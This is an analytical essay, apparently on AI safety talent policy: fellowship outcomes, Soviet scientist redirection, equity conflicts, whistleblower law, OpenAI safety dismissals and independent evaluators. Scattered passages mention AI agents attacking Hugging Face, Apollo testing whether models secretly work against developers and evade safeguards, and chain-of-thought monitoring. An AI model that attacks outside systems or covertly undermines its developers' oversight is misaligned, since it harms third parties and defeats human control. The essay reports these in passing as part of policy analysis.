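This survey also has a problem with its categories. In the analysis of 106 respondents, the counts add up to 101 people at AI safety organisations and 86 at frontier companies, so at least 81 people must be in both groups. Perhaps MATS counted a safety team at Anthropic as both, or counted a mentor's employer as the fellow's own. The data may also contain an error. These figures therefore don't show that four-fifths of these alumni joined frontier companies, or that nearly all of them stayed out.

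A better count would record the employer, the team and the work separately. For example, "Anthropic, pretraining, data quality" is much more informative than "AI safety". MATS said in 2024 that it was researching where each of its alumni worked, mostly from public information, so it may already have much of the data needed.

### What would have happened without the programme

None of these follow-up studies had a comparison group, so they can't show how many of the alumni would have gone into safety anyway.

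When MATS surveyed its alumni, 78% of those who had published research said that a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, though "possibly" is a low bar. The founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, made the stronger claim that the organisation definitely wouldn't exist without MATS. He developed its research plan and found some of its first staff there. But another former participant said that they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% sure that this change was for the better.

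In 2023, Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS, also surveyed 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked what had influenced their careers. Sixty percent listed a programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving funded among their four most important influences. University groups were the most common, at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20%. Only 2% listed MATS, which was still new. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites this survey to support the view that the field would have grown much less without deliberate recruitment.

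The result is more convincing because the respondents didn't see a list of programmes to choose from. But some of them came from the recruiting organisations, and they knew who was asking. The survey also left out most of the people for whom recruitment had failed or backfired. If 1,000 students attend workshops, 100 go into safety and 60 of those credit the workshops, a survey of the 100 will give a figure of 60%. That figure would be the same whether none or 300 of the other 900 went into capabilities research.

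MATS could get much better evidence from its own admissions. When mentors can't choose between two applicants, they could draw lots. If 40 of 80 applicants got places by lot, and two years later 32 of the fellows and 24 of those who missed out worked in safety, the fellowship would have brought about eight more people into the field. MATS could also compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off for reaching the mentors, since applicants one point apart hardly differ in ability. Either study would require MATS to keep in touch with the people it rejected, which would be a nuisance but would cost little compared with the tens of thousands of dollars it spends on each fellow.

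### The break-even sum

Even if a programme sends some people into capabilities research, it may do more good than harm. Suppose one extra safety researcher offsets the harm done by r extra capabilities researchers. Eight safety researchers then offset 8r capabilities researchers, so a programme that produces eight of the first and one of the second does net good if

8r > 1

So the programme does more good than harm only if r exceeds 0.125, meaning that a safety researcher does more than an eighth as much good as a capabilities researcher does harm.

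The MATS commenter thought that one typical new safety researcher might offset 100 capabilities researchers, and that ten would also be a reasonable guess. Another participant used invented figures to explain why the number could be so high. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 people to each group, capabilities research grows by 5% and safety research by 50%. If equal percentage growth in the two fields cancels out, each safety researcher offsets ten capabilities researchers. This result depends mostly on that last assumption, which may not hold because a field can grow by 50% without becoming 50% better at solving its main problem.

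The calculation becomes less favourable if some safety jobs also advance capabilities, as work on human feedback did. A participant in the same discussion worried that methods for controlling today's models might speed up progress but fail on much stronger models. The break-even value then depends on how common such jobs are and how much they advance capabilities.

| What the eight "safety" jobs do | Value that r must exceed |
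|---|---|
| None advances capabilities | 0.125 |
| Four also advance capabilities, at half the rate of a capabilities job | 0.375 |
| All eight also advance capabilities, at half that rate | 0.625 |
| All eight also advance capabilities, at the full rate | 1.125 |
| Four are really capabilities jobs and do nothing for safety | 1.25 |

With r at 10, the programme passes easily in every row. For someone who thinks safety research does about as much good as capabilities research does harm, r is near 1, and the programme passes in the first three rows but fails in the last two. If safety research currently achieves nothing, r is zero and the programme fails whatever the ratio of jobs. One participant called most current alignment work useless, but added that this is true of most work in any field and that safety organisations do most of their good by helping people understand the situation.

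The sum also treats every job as a result of the programme. A programme might have 90 alumni, with 80 working in safety and ten in capabilities. If 60 would have been in safety and four in capabilities anyway, the programme added 20 people to safety and six to capabilities, and r must exceed 0.3 for it to have done good overall. But if 16 would otherwise have gone into capabilities, the programme reduced the number in capabilities by six and did good even if its alumni's safety research was worthless. The ratio is eight to one in both cases, so it isn't enough on its own to show whether a fellowship helps.

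### Whether field-building helped create the frontier companies

A count of jobs gives the founder of a company the same weight as its newest engineer. If a programme has 800 alumni in safety and 100 in capabilities, the break-even value is 0.125. If one of those 100 founds a company that draws another 200 people into capabilities research, the value rises to 0.375.

Critics think something like this has already happened on a much larger scale. In the March 2026 discussion, one participant argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, loosely speaking, results of early efforts to interest people in catastrophic risk. If those companies count as results of field-building, the participant wrote, then field-building has probably been "strongly net negative to date", though it wasn't clear that they should count. The connection is clearest for Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI over safety.

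One reply was that anyone who blames field-building for the companies must also credit it with the movement that warned about them. That movement spent years thinking about the danger before most people took it seriously, and it gave the public a source of explanations. The person who made this argument still thought field-building's overall effect had quite plausibly been negative.

The essay's author, who makes grants for field-building at Coefficient Giving, was more confident. She doubted that the movement had caused the companies to appear much earlier, or that society would have used the extra time well. She argued that without the movement, the world would be facing the same risks with less understanding of them. She also expected future programmes to speed up AI much less than past ones might have, because so many other people and so much money are now going into it.

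The last point is strong, because a fellowship with 120 places can hardly change total interest in AI in 2026, whereas a few introductions could have mattered a great deal in 2010. The arguments about the past are harder to assess, because nobody in the exchange estimated how much later the companies would have appeared without field-building. Even a modest increase in preparation could have made up for losing six months, but the movement would have needed to achieve an enormous amount to make up for losing ten years.

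One participant suggested that new programmes are better judged by where they send people. Some send recruits to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or becoming more powerful themselves, while others send them to jobs that reward them for helping people understand what is happening. By this test, a fellow who goes to METR is a better result than one who joins a frontier company, even if both have "safety" in their job titles. People who think the companies' safety teams do essential work will reject this test.

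The author also mentioned other ways field-building can do harm, such as misrepresenting important ideas or giving influence to people who misuse it. Her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, so she knew the subject unusually well but also had a professional interest in the answer.

### Paying Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian work

Redirection programmes try to change what people do with dangerous skills they already have. The best-known example began when the Soviet Union collapsed. State funding for science in Russia fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, an account of a 2004 lecture. Western governments feared that scientists who could no longer support their families would sell their knowledge to states such as Iran or North Korea.

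The European Union, Japan, Russia and the United States set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which began work in 1994. Teams of scientists competed for its grants for civilian research, and each team had to include some weapons researchers. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (Gerber and Ball, 2008) reports that by December 2007 the ISTC had funded 2,578 projects with 69,218 participants, at a cost of $785.2 million. That is about $11,300 per participant.

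To find out whether this worked, the US State Department paid for a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. A Russian polling firm interviewed them between November 2002 and January 2003 at 20 institutes that did both civilian and military research. Only 7.4% of the people it contacted refused. Half of the scientists interviewed had received Western grants, 12% had applied without success, and 38% had never applied.

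Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, found that about a fifth of the Russian scientists they surveyed (21%, according to the Wilson Center) would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. The share was 12% among scientists who had received a Western grant and 25% among those who had not, including rejected applicants. Scientists who had worked on weapons were neither more nor less willing to go than the others.

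If grants caused the whole difference, funding 1,000 scientists would reduce the number willing to consider such a job from 250 to 120. At $11,300 per scientist, that comes to about $87,000 for each one who changed their mind. If grants caused only half the difference, the cost would double to about $174,000. Either amount would be well worth paying to stop one competent person from helping to build a nuclear weapon, but most of those 130 people would presumably never have taken such a job.

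### Whether selection explains the difference

Scientists who won Western grants may already have been less willing than others to work for hostile states, because they had chosen to seek Western money and had succeeded in a competition for it. Even without a grant, a good scientist with friends in Germany has less reason to consider working for Iran than a struggling one who speaks only Russian.

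The results for Russian grants count against part of this explanation. Russian foundations awarded money competitively too, but a 2005 conference paper on the survey, also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, reports that their grants did not reduce scientists' willingness to go. If winners of Western grants were less willing only because they were abler or more enterprising, one would expect winners of Russian grants to be less willing too. Western grants may have worked better because they were larger or because they brought scientists into contact with foreign colleagues. But people who liked the West may also have been more likely to apply for Western grants, and the Russian results can't rule that out.

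Rejected applicants make a better comparison group, because they had also wanted Western money. The survey deliberately included extra rejected applicants, but the published 25% combines them with scientists who never applied. There were also only about 72 of them. If a quarter of all rejected applicants were willing to go, a sample of that size could easily give anything from 15% to 35%. Some difference in ability would also remain, because applicants were chosen by competition.

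The interviewers promised scientists confidentiality but told them that the study was meant to evaluate Western programmes, so anyone hoping for another grant had a reason not to express an interest in North Korea. This could account for part of the 13-point gap without any difference in what scientists would do. Grants probably did make scientists somewhat less willing to go, since regular pay and foreign colleagues are reasons to stay at home, but the gap is better treated as a high estimate of that effect.

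The sample also left out important groups. The authorities in charge of the closed nuclear weapons institutes would not let the researchers in. At the open institutes, interviewers had to replace 83 of the scientists originally chosen because they no longer worked there, and another 130 because they were abroad or somewhere distant. The survey was about leaving the country, but it missed many of the people who had already left. A survey of MATS alumni may similarly miss those who have lost touch with the field.

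### From willingness to conduct

People who say they would consider a job may not take it. Schweitzer (2000) writes in *Swords into Market Shares* that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders or handymen. For most, the realistic alternative to weapons research was an ordinary job in a Russian city.

Nobody has a full count of the scientists who left. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* cites a Pentagon adviser's estimate that about 300 former scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, had emigrated, but no one knew how many had gone to countries suspected of developing such weapons. The article describes a former laboratory director who, desperate for work, offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in 1992.

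Scientists could also pass on their knowledge without moving abroad. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a growing problem of Russian institutes training foreign specialists. In 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. The poll could have missed scientists who taught on such courses, because they could truthfully have said they would never work in Iran.

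### Counting participants instead of careers

The redirection programmes were supposed to give weapons scientists permanent civilian jobs. According to the Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise*, the ISTC, its sister centre in Kyiv and a US Energy Department programme increasingly settled for "engagement", meaning short research projects that provided temporary income. These projects were easier to arrange, and the programmes could report an impressive number to Congress, with tens of thousands of scientists engaged. But they never created more than a few thousand jobs, and they didn't check how many lasted.

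The change also affected who got the money. Older scientists were the main worry, because their salaries had collapsed and they lacked the skills for commercial work. Younger ones were more attractive research partners, but many expected to stay in the Russian weapons complex anyway. Digges (2008) reports that US auditors found the Energy Department's programme had often paid scientists too young to have worked on Soviet weapons, and had helped Russia and Ukraine train new scientists.

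Engagement had some value. A scientist with a two-year grant has two years to look for something better, and 61% of those surveyed in 2002–03 said that Western money had encouraged Russian scientists to do more non-military work. But an organisation that reports how many people it has helped will be tempted to help those who are easiest to reach. AI safety fellowships face the same temptation when they report fellows, papers and citations, since the applicants most likely to publish may need the programme least.

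A fellowship designed to redirect people would recruit applicants who are about to take capabilities jobs, and would measure how many turned those jobs down. It would have to offer more than the ISTC did. A grant of $11,300 could make a large difference to a Russian physicist whose salary had collapsed, but it would make little difference to a researcher with an offer from OpenAI.

It may be cheaper to hire people who have the skills but no such offer. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, looked for such people in IT consultancies, which take on technical projects for other companies. They estimated that 403 firms employed about 1,100 people capable of machine-learning research, with a plausible range of about 250 to 3,200. Eight firms completed a three-day trial on a safety research task, and five did well enough for at least a conditional recommendation.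 The AI agents that took the same test in 2025 all failed, but today's agents are much better, so some of this work may no longer need consultants.

Consultants are easy to recruit because their employer accepts a contract and assigns them to it. They don't have to change careers or hold a particular view about extinction risk. But when the contract ends, they are free to work for a frontier AI company that pays more.

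## Contracts, laws and employers that shape who joins and who stays

Contracts and laws can change the terms of work for thousands of people at once, while a fellowship changes the options of only the few who get a place. For staff at frontier AI companies, the terms that matter most are what they own, what they may say after leaving and whom they may warn. It also matters whether anyone else would pay them to do similar work.

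### Shares held by people who judge safety

The person who decides whether a model is safe enough to release usually owns part of the company that wants to release it. If she holds $10 million in shares and a delay would cut the share price by a tenth, a warning that delays the release would cost her $1 million. American rules forbid accountants from owning shares in the listed companies they audit, for much the same reason.

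In the replies to Joe Carlsmith's announcement that he was joining Anthropic, people argued at length about whether owning company shares biases safety judgements. A critic thought that anyone evaluating Claude's character should make sure they would not lose a fortune by finding the model unsafe. An Anthropic employee answered that shares hardly affected their own judgement, and that colleagues' opinions and the comfort of a secure, prestigious job influenced it much more. Another reader pointed out that people don't notice everything that sways them. The employee accepted that outsiders had good reason to be sceptical. Nobody seems to have published a study comparing the safety judgements of staff with and without shares, so the size of the bias is unknown.

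Carlsmith decided to accept the shares for now and give them up later if the conflict of interest looked too serious. He wanted the money partly to donate and partly for his family, security and freedom to choose later work. He also noted that the conflict is worst among a company's leaders, who own the most shares and have the most power over its decisions.

| Arrangement | What it would achieve | Main drawback |
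|---|---|---|
| Cash instead of shares for all staff | Removes the conflict for leaders and engineers too | Very expensive |
| Cash of equal value for safety staff only | Removes it for the people who assess models | Leaders who can overrule them still own shares |
| No shares for safety staff, and nothing in their place | Removes it cheaply | Makes safety jobs pay much less than capabilities jobs |
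| Safety staff refuse shares voluntarily | Removes it for those who refuse | The most scrupulous people take the pay cut |
| Staff pledge shares to charity | Reduces the employee's personal stake | The charity's income still depends on the share price |

Carlsmith objects to lower pay for safety work because many strong researchers are somewhat interested in safety but also want to be well paid. If a safety job paid $400,000 and a capabilities job paid $2 million, a company would lose many of them to its own capabilities teams.

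Paying safety staff the full value of their shares in cash avoids that problem. If a company had 200 of them and each received $1.5 million a year in shares, the change would cost $300 million a year. Doing the same for 5,300 employees would cost about $8 billion a year. Cash might also attract more people who expect governments to restrict AI and so place little value on the shares.

Refusing shares also affects how credible someone is, though the effect depends on the audience. The public can't easily tell what is in a company's financial interest, so a spokesperson without shares is easier to trust. Inside the company, someone who owns shares and argues for a costly delay may be more persuasive, because colleagues can see that the speaker would lose money too.

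Anthropic also encourages staff to donate their shares. According to an employee in the same discussion, the company matches donations from relatively early employees three to one, on up to half of their equity, and donations from later employees one to one, on up to a quarter. An early employee with $10 million in shares could pledge $5 million and send $20 million to charity, including the match. A later employee with the same amount could pledge $2.5 million and send $5 million.

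Donation matching gives idealistic people another reason to join and to stay until their shares vest. It only partly solves the conflict of interest. If the match rises and falls with the share price, a warning that halves the price costs the early employee $2.5 million of the shares they kept and costs the charities $10 million. An employee who believes those charities save lives may find the charities' loss harder to accept than their own.

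Independent safety groups have a similar problem when their donors own AI shares. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant, and that a possible $40 billion a year in future funding depends on two companies going public. A researcher who leaves Anthropic to avoid owning its shares may then be paid with money from a former colleague's shares.

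### Agreements not to criticise

A confidentiality agreement forbids people from revealing private information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism even when it relies on public facts, so a former employee who signs one can't call the company's published safety plan weak.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or disclose the agreement. Those who refused risked losing equity that had already vested, the news site Vox revealed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign even though he expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth. After Vox's report, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the terms and released former employees from their promises, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each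 other.

A threat like this can work even if a company never carries it out, because few people will risk losing most of their savings. Kokotajlo's refusal is striking partly because it was so unusual. But the public can't know how many others would otherwise have spoken, since the agreement was designed to stop them from saying so.

Anthropic had used similar terms on a smaller scale, in some severance agreements. In July 2024 one of its co-founders acknowledged this, said the company was removing them, and promised not to enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. Google DeepMind has used non-compete clauses in Britain that made some staff wait up to a year before joining a competitor, according to a 2025 Business Insider report. California law voids nearly all such clauses, so a researcher in San Francisco can usually join a rival immediately.

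People who left Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 criticised their former employers openly, which suggests that blanket bans on criticism are no longer normal at these companies. Their criticism doesn't rule out private settlements, because anyone who took money to stay silent would not have appeared in the news.

Employers can also restrict what staff publish while they still work there. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* mentions that Miles Brundage, a former senior adviser at OpenAI, gave publishing restrictions as one reason he left. Dropping non-disparagement terms doesn't help someone whose main complaint rests on an unpublished experiment.

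There is a case for letting both sides of a personal dispute agree to stop attacking each other. A company may pay more to settle if it knows the quarrel will end, and the employee may prefer the money. An agreement that still allowed people to raise safety concerns would preserve most of that benefit.

### Protection for people who report danger

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI released its former staff from their promises, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*). Only seven of the 13 gave their names, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

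The letter, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprints in full, asks companies to make four commitments. They would not punish criticism by taking away vested equity. They would provide an anonymous way to report dangers to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would let staff discuss risks openly as long as staff protect trade secrets. They would not retaliate against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mainly cover illegal conduct, and many of the signers' concerns were about legal conduct.

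OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee (Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). *The Open Letter*, from CASMI, a centre at Northwestern University, criticizes the signers for writing about legal agreements instead of the dangers themselves, and Platformer also noted how few details they gave. The complaint is understandable, but the signers could hardly give details that they said their confidentiality agreements prevented them from sharing.

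California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adopts part of what the signers wanted. It bars frontier developers from using contracts or dismissal to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger doesn't have to involve breaking a law. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

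The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so a pretraining engineer who notices something alarming may not be covered. It also applies only to reports made to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, so the law does not protect an employee who tells a journalist or an independent evaluator.

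European rules are broader in some ways. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and it sometimes protects people who go to the press, for example when the danger is imminent. But the report must concern a breach of European law. A researcher employed in San Francisco might also struggle to get a European court's help against an American employer.

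Federal protection for whistleblowers in the United States depends mainly on the kind of offence they report. People who report securities fraud have strong rights, which became more useful to Anthropic employees when the company listed its shares. An employee who believed the company had misled investors about a serious safety problem could report that as fraud, but a model's danger would not count as fraud if the company had described it truthfully. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI whistleblower bill in May 2025 to fill such gaps.

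### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni from its safety staff. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust their work required (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). A week later, the three replied with a four-page letter to the company's safety oversight groups (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

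Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He says the company told him, verbally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He responded that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that OpenAI was still writing its policies for such investigations during this one, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.

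Wang, a programme manager, says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given the access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT had not. Her inbox mixed the two accounts, so she opened a sensitive message by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. Monitors often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and some new designs could make this harder. He says he kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a post in which he said he believed the three researchers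 lost their jobs for putting safety above OpenAI's near-term interests.

All three deny giving The Information the material for its September article about security concerns over OpenAI's Astra model. They say the article undermined their work.

OpenAI disputes their version of events. It wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026), and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, and did not link the dismissals to their communication with METR. OpenAI has not published the evidence. It may have good reasons, such as the privacy of the people involved, but outsiders are left to compare the three's detailed account with the company's general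 one, and both sides have an interest in the dispute.

Both sides could be partly right. If the rules for working with METR were changing from week to week, Korbak could have believed a conversation was allowed while his managers believed it was not. This fits his case better than Wang's, where the dispute is over how she used the access.

The researchers' case also shows how narrow SB 53 is. All three probably had the kind of job the law covers. But it doesn't list METR or rival companies as recipients of protected reports, so it would not protect the researchers' conversations with them, however dangerous the subject. Balesni's discussions with executives and board members might qualify if they concerned a specific and substantial danger. If he could show that such a report contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed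 him anyway.

OpenAI has faced this accusation before. In 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information (The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner says he had earlier received an official warning for sending the board a memo about the company's weak defences against espionage (summarised in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*). Companies need to protect secrets, and safety researchers often want them to protect model files much better. But confidentiality rules can also give an employer a respectable reason to remove a critic, and outsiders can seldom tell whether someone was dismissed for leaking or for criticising the company.

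Korbak and colleagues say the dismissals made former colleagues afraid to speak, and they asked OpenAI to set out in writing how staff may work with outside groups. Their claim about fear is plausible, but they are not neutral, and an anonymous survey of OpenAI's remaining safety staff would be much better evidence.

They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or restrict outside assessors. The first fear proved wrong on 16 November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors who would work inside the company. The second fear was more accurate, because the programme offers considerably less than the employee-like access Altman promised evaluators in September.

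NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that such programmes have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

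These rules would have spared Korbak some uncertainty. But managers would also learn which unapproved employees wanted to talk to an assessor, and a frightened employee would want to hide that.

### Forbidding people to work on advanced chips in China

A government can also forbid its people to do certain work. On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The same rules required "US persons" to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips at Chinese factories. The term covers citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, and anyone physically in the United States. Support includes delivering or servicing equipment, even if it contains nothing American.

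A licence became necessary if a factory made advanced-design logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or certain advanced memory chips. Wilful violations carried up to 20 years in prison.

People stopped work within days. ASML, a Dutch company that makes lithography machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rules. US toolmakers such as Lam Research and KLA withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory, China's leading maker of flash memory. The Financial Times reported that Yangtze Memory had asked American employees in core technical jobs to leave. The Wall Street Journal had found at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies, and all of them now had to consider whether to give up their jobs or their US citizenship.

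The rule changed who did a job faster than any professional code or pledge described so far. It did not have to change anyone's opinion of the work, and employers enforced it because they feared being held liable themselves. It also applied to all Americans at once, so one American could not replace another.

The rule's effect is much harder to judge. Chinese companies lost experienced people and foreign technicians who knew how to keep complicated machines running. But in August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese company SMIC, much more advanced than the 14-nanometre threshold. Progress might have been faster without the rule. The export controls on equipment began at the same time, so it is hard to separate the effect of losing American staff from the effect of losing American machines.

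People can also change nationality. Gerald Yin, founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, later gave up his American citizenship and became a Chinese citizen again. That would be an enormous sacrifice for most people, but a rule aimed at a few dozen executives can lose much of its effect if a few of them do the same. The rule also burdened people because of their citizenship rather than anything they had done, and it gave Chinese companies a strong reason to train replacements.

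A similar rule for frontier AI would need a threshold that employers could recognise. It is fairly clear whether someone is servicing a machine at a 14-nanometre factory, but not whether they are doing "capabilities research", because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more useful. A ban on working for a named company, or on unlicensed training runs above a set size, would be easier to enforce. People of other nationalities could still do the work unless their governments adopted the same ban.

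### Independent evaluators and public institutes

People who object to a frontier company don't have to leave the field if someone else will hire them. METR is the best-known alternative for those who want to test advanced models. Its *Careers* page says its base salaries are competitive with those of top AI companies, and its adverts support this. A post from around late 2023 offered $158,000 to $276,000 (METR). More recent figures appear in METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* and *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, and in an advert for a cyberforensics specialist quoted in Ottenheimer's *METR DFIR Role* (2026).

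| Job | Advertised pay a year |
|---|---|
| METR, technical post, about 2023 | $158,000–$276,000 |
| METR, researcher | $250,000–$450,000, or more for exceptional people |
| METR, evaluation engineer | $286,000–$503,000 |
| METR, cyberforensics specialist, 2026 | $402,048–$578,583 |
| Anthropic, staff software engineer, 2026 | $320,000–$405,000, plus equity |
| UK AI Security Institute, technical posts, 2025 | About £65,000–£145,000 |

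An engineer moving from Anthropic to METR may keep the same salary but gives up equity, which could be worth millions of dollars for an early employee. High salaries probably help METR most in recruiting people who have recently joined a frontier company or have not yet joined one. When someone moves to METR from a frontier company, METR may also gain more than the company loses, because the company can replace safety staff more easily.

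Access to models used to be a strong reason to choose a frontier company, but it is a weaker one now that some outside evaluators get access too. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). At OpenAI, METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement-learning run for misbehaviour that existing tests may have missed, and Apollo will place a team of six there for four months (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

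The companies keep some control over what these people publish. Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its report. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, which is valuable because readers would then know where to look next.

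Critics doubt that evaluators can be independent on these terms. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An auditor with such ties might have to step aside. Ottenheimer makes similar objections to METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. That report relied on data that OpenAI had assembled and about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI had donated.

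These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons for a researcher to refuse a job there, because the realistic alternative for now is often no outside inspection. An evaluator who hopes to join Anthropic in two years may still hesitate to embarrass it. OpenAI's programme includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should reduce that hesitation if the periods are long enough.

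The work is also growing faster than the staff. Six people inside Anthropic is roughly one for every 880 employees. METR says it ran many evaluations at once for a recent industry-wide assessment, but not yet with the scale, speed and reliability that a formal role in regulation would require. In August it disclosed that someone had stolen an access key and spent about $600,000 of its computing credits over three weeks before anyone noticed. The theft suggests that METR needed more people looking after its own systems.

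Frontier companies can also buy some of the alternative employers that were meant to examine them. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Had it agreed, its researchers would have become employees of a frontier company without applying to one.

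The UK AI Security Institute has a different kind of independence, because it is part of a government and sells nothing to the companies. By 2025 it employed more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. The top of the pay range for these staff was about $190,000, roughly 60% of the lowest salary Anthropic advertised for a staff engineer a year later. The mission, colleagues and access to ministers presumably made up for some of the difference.

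The UK AI Security Institute's access to unreleased models has depended largely on AI companies' agreement, as METR's does. What its staff work on also depends on ministers' priorities. When the government changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A researcher who had joined to study discrimination would have had to change subject or employer.
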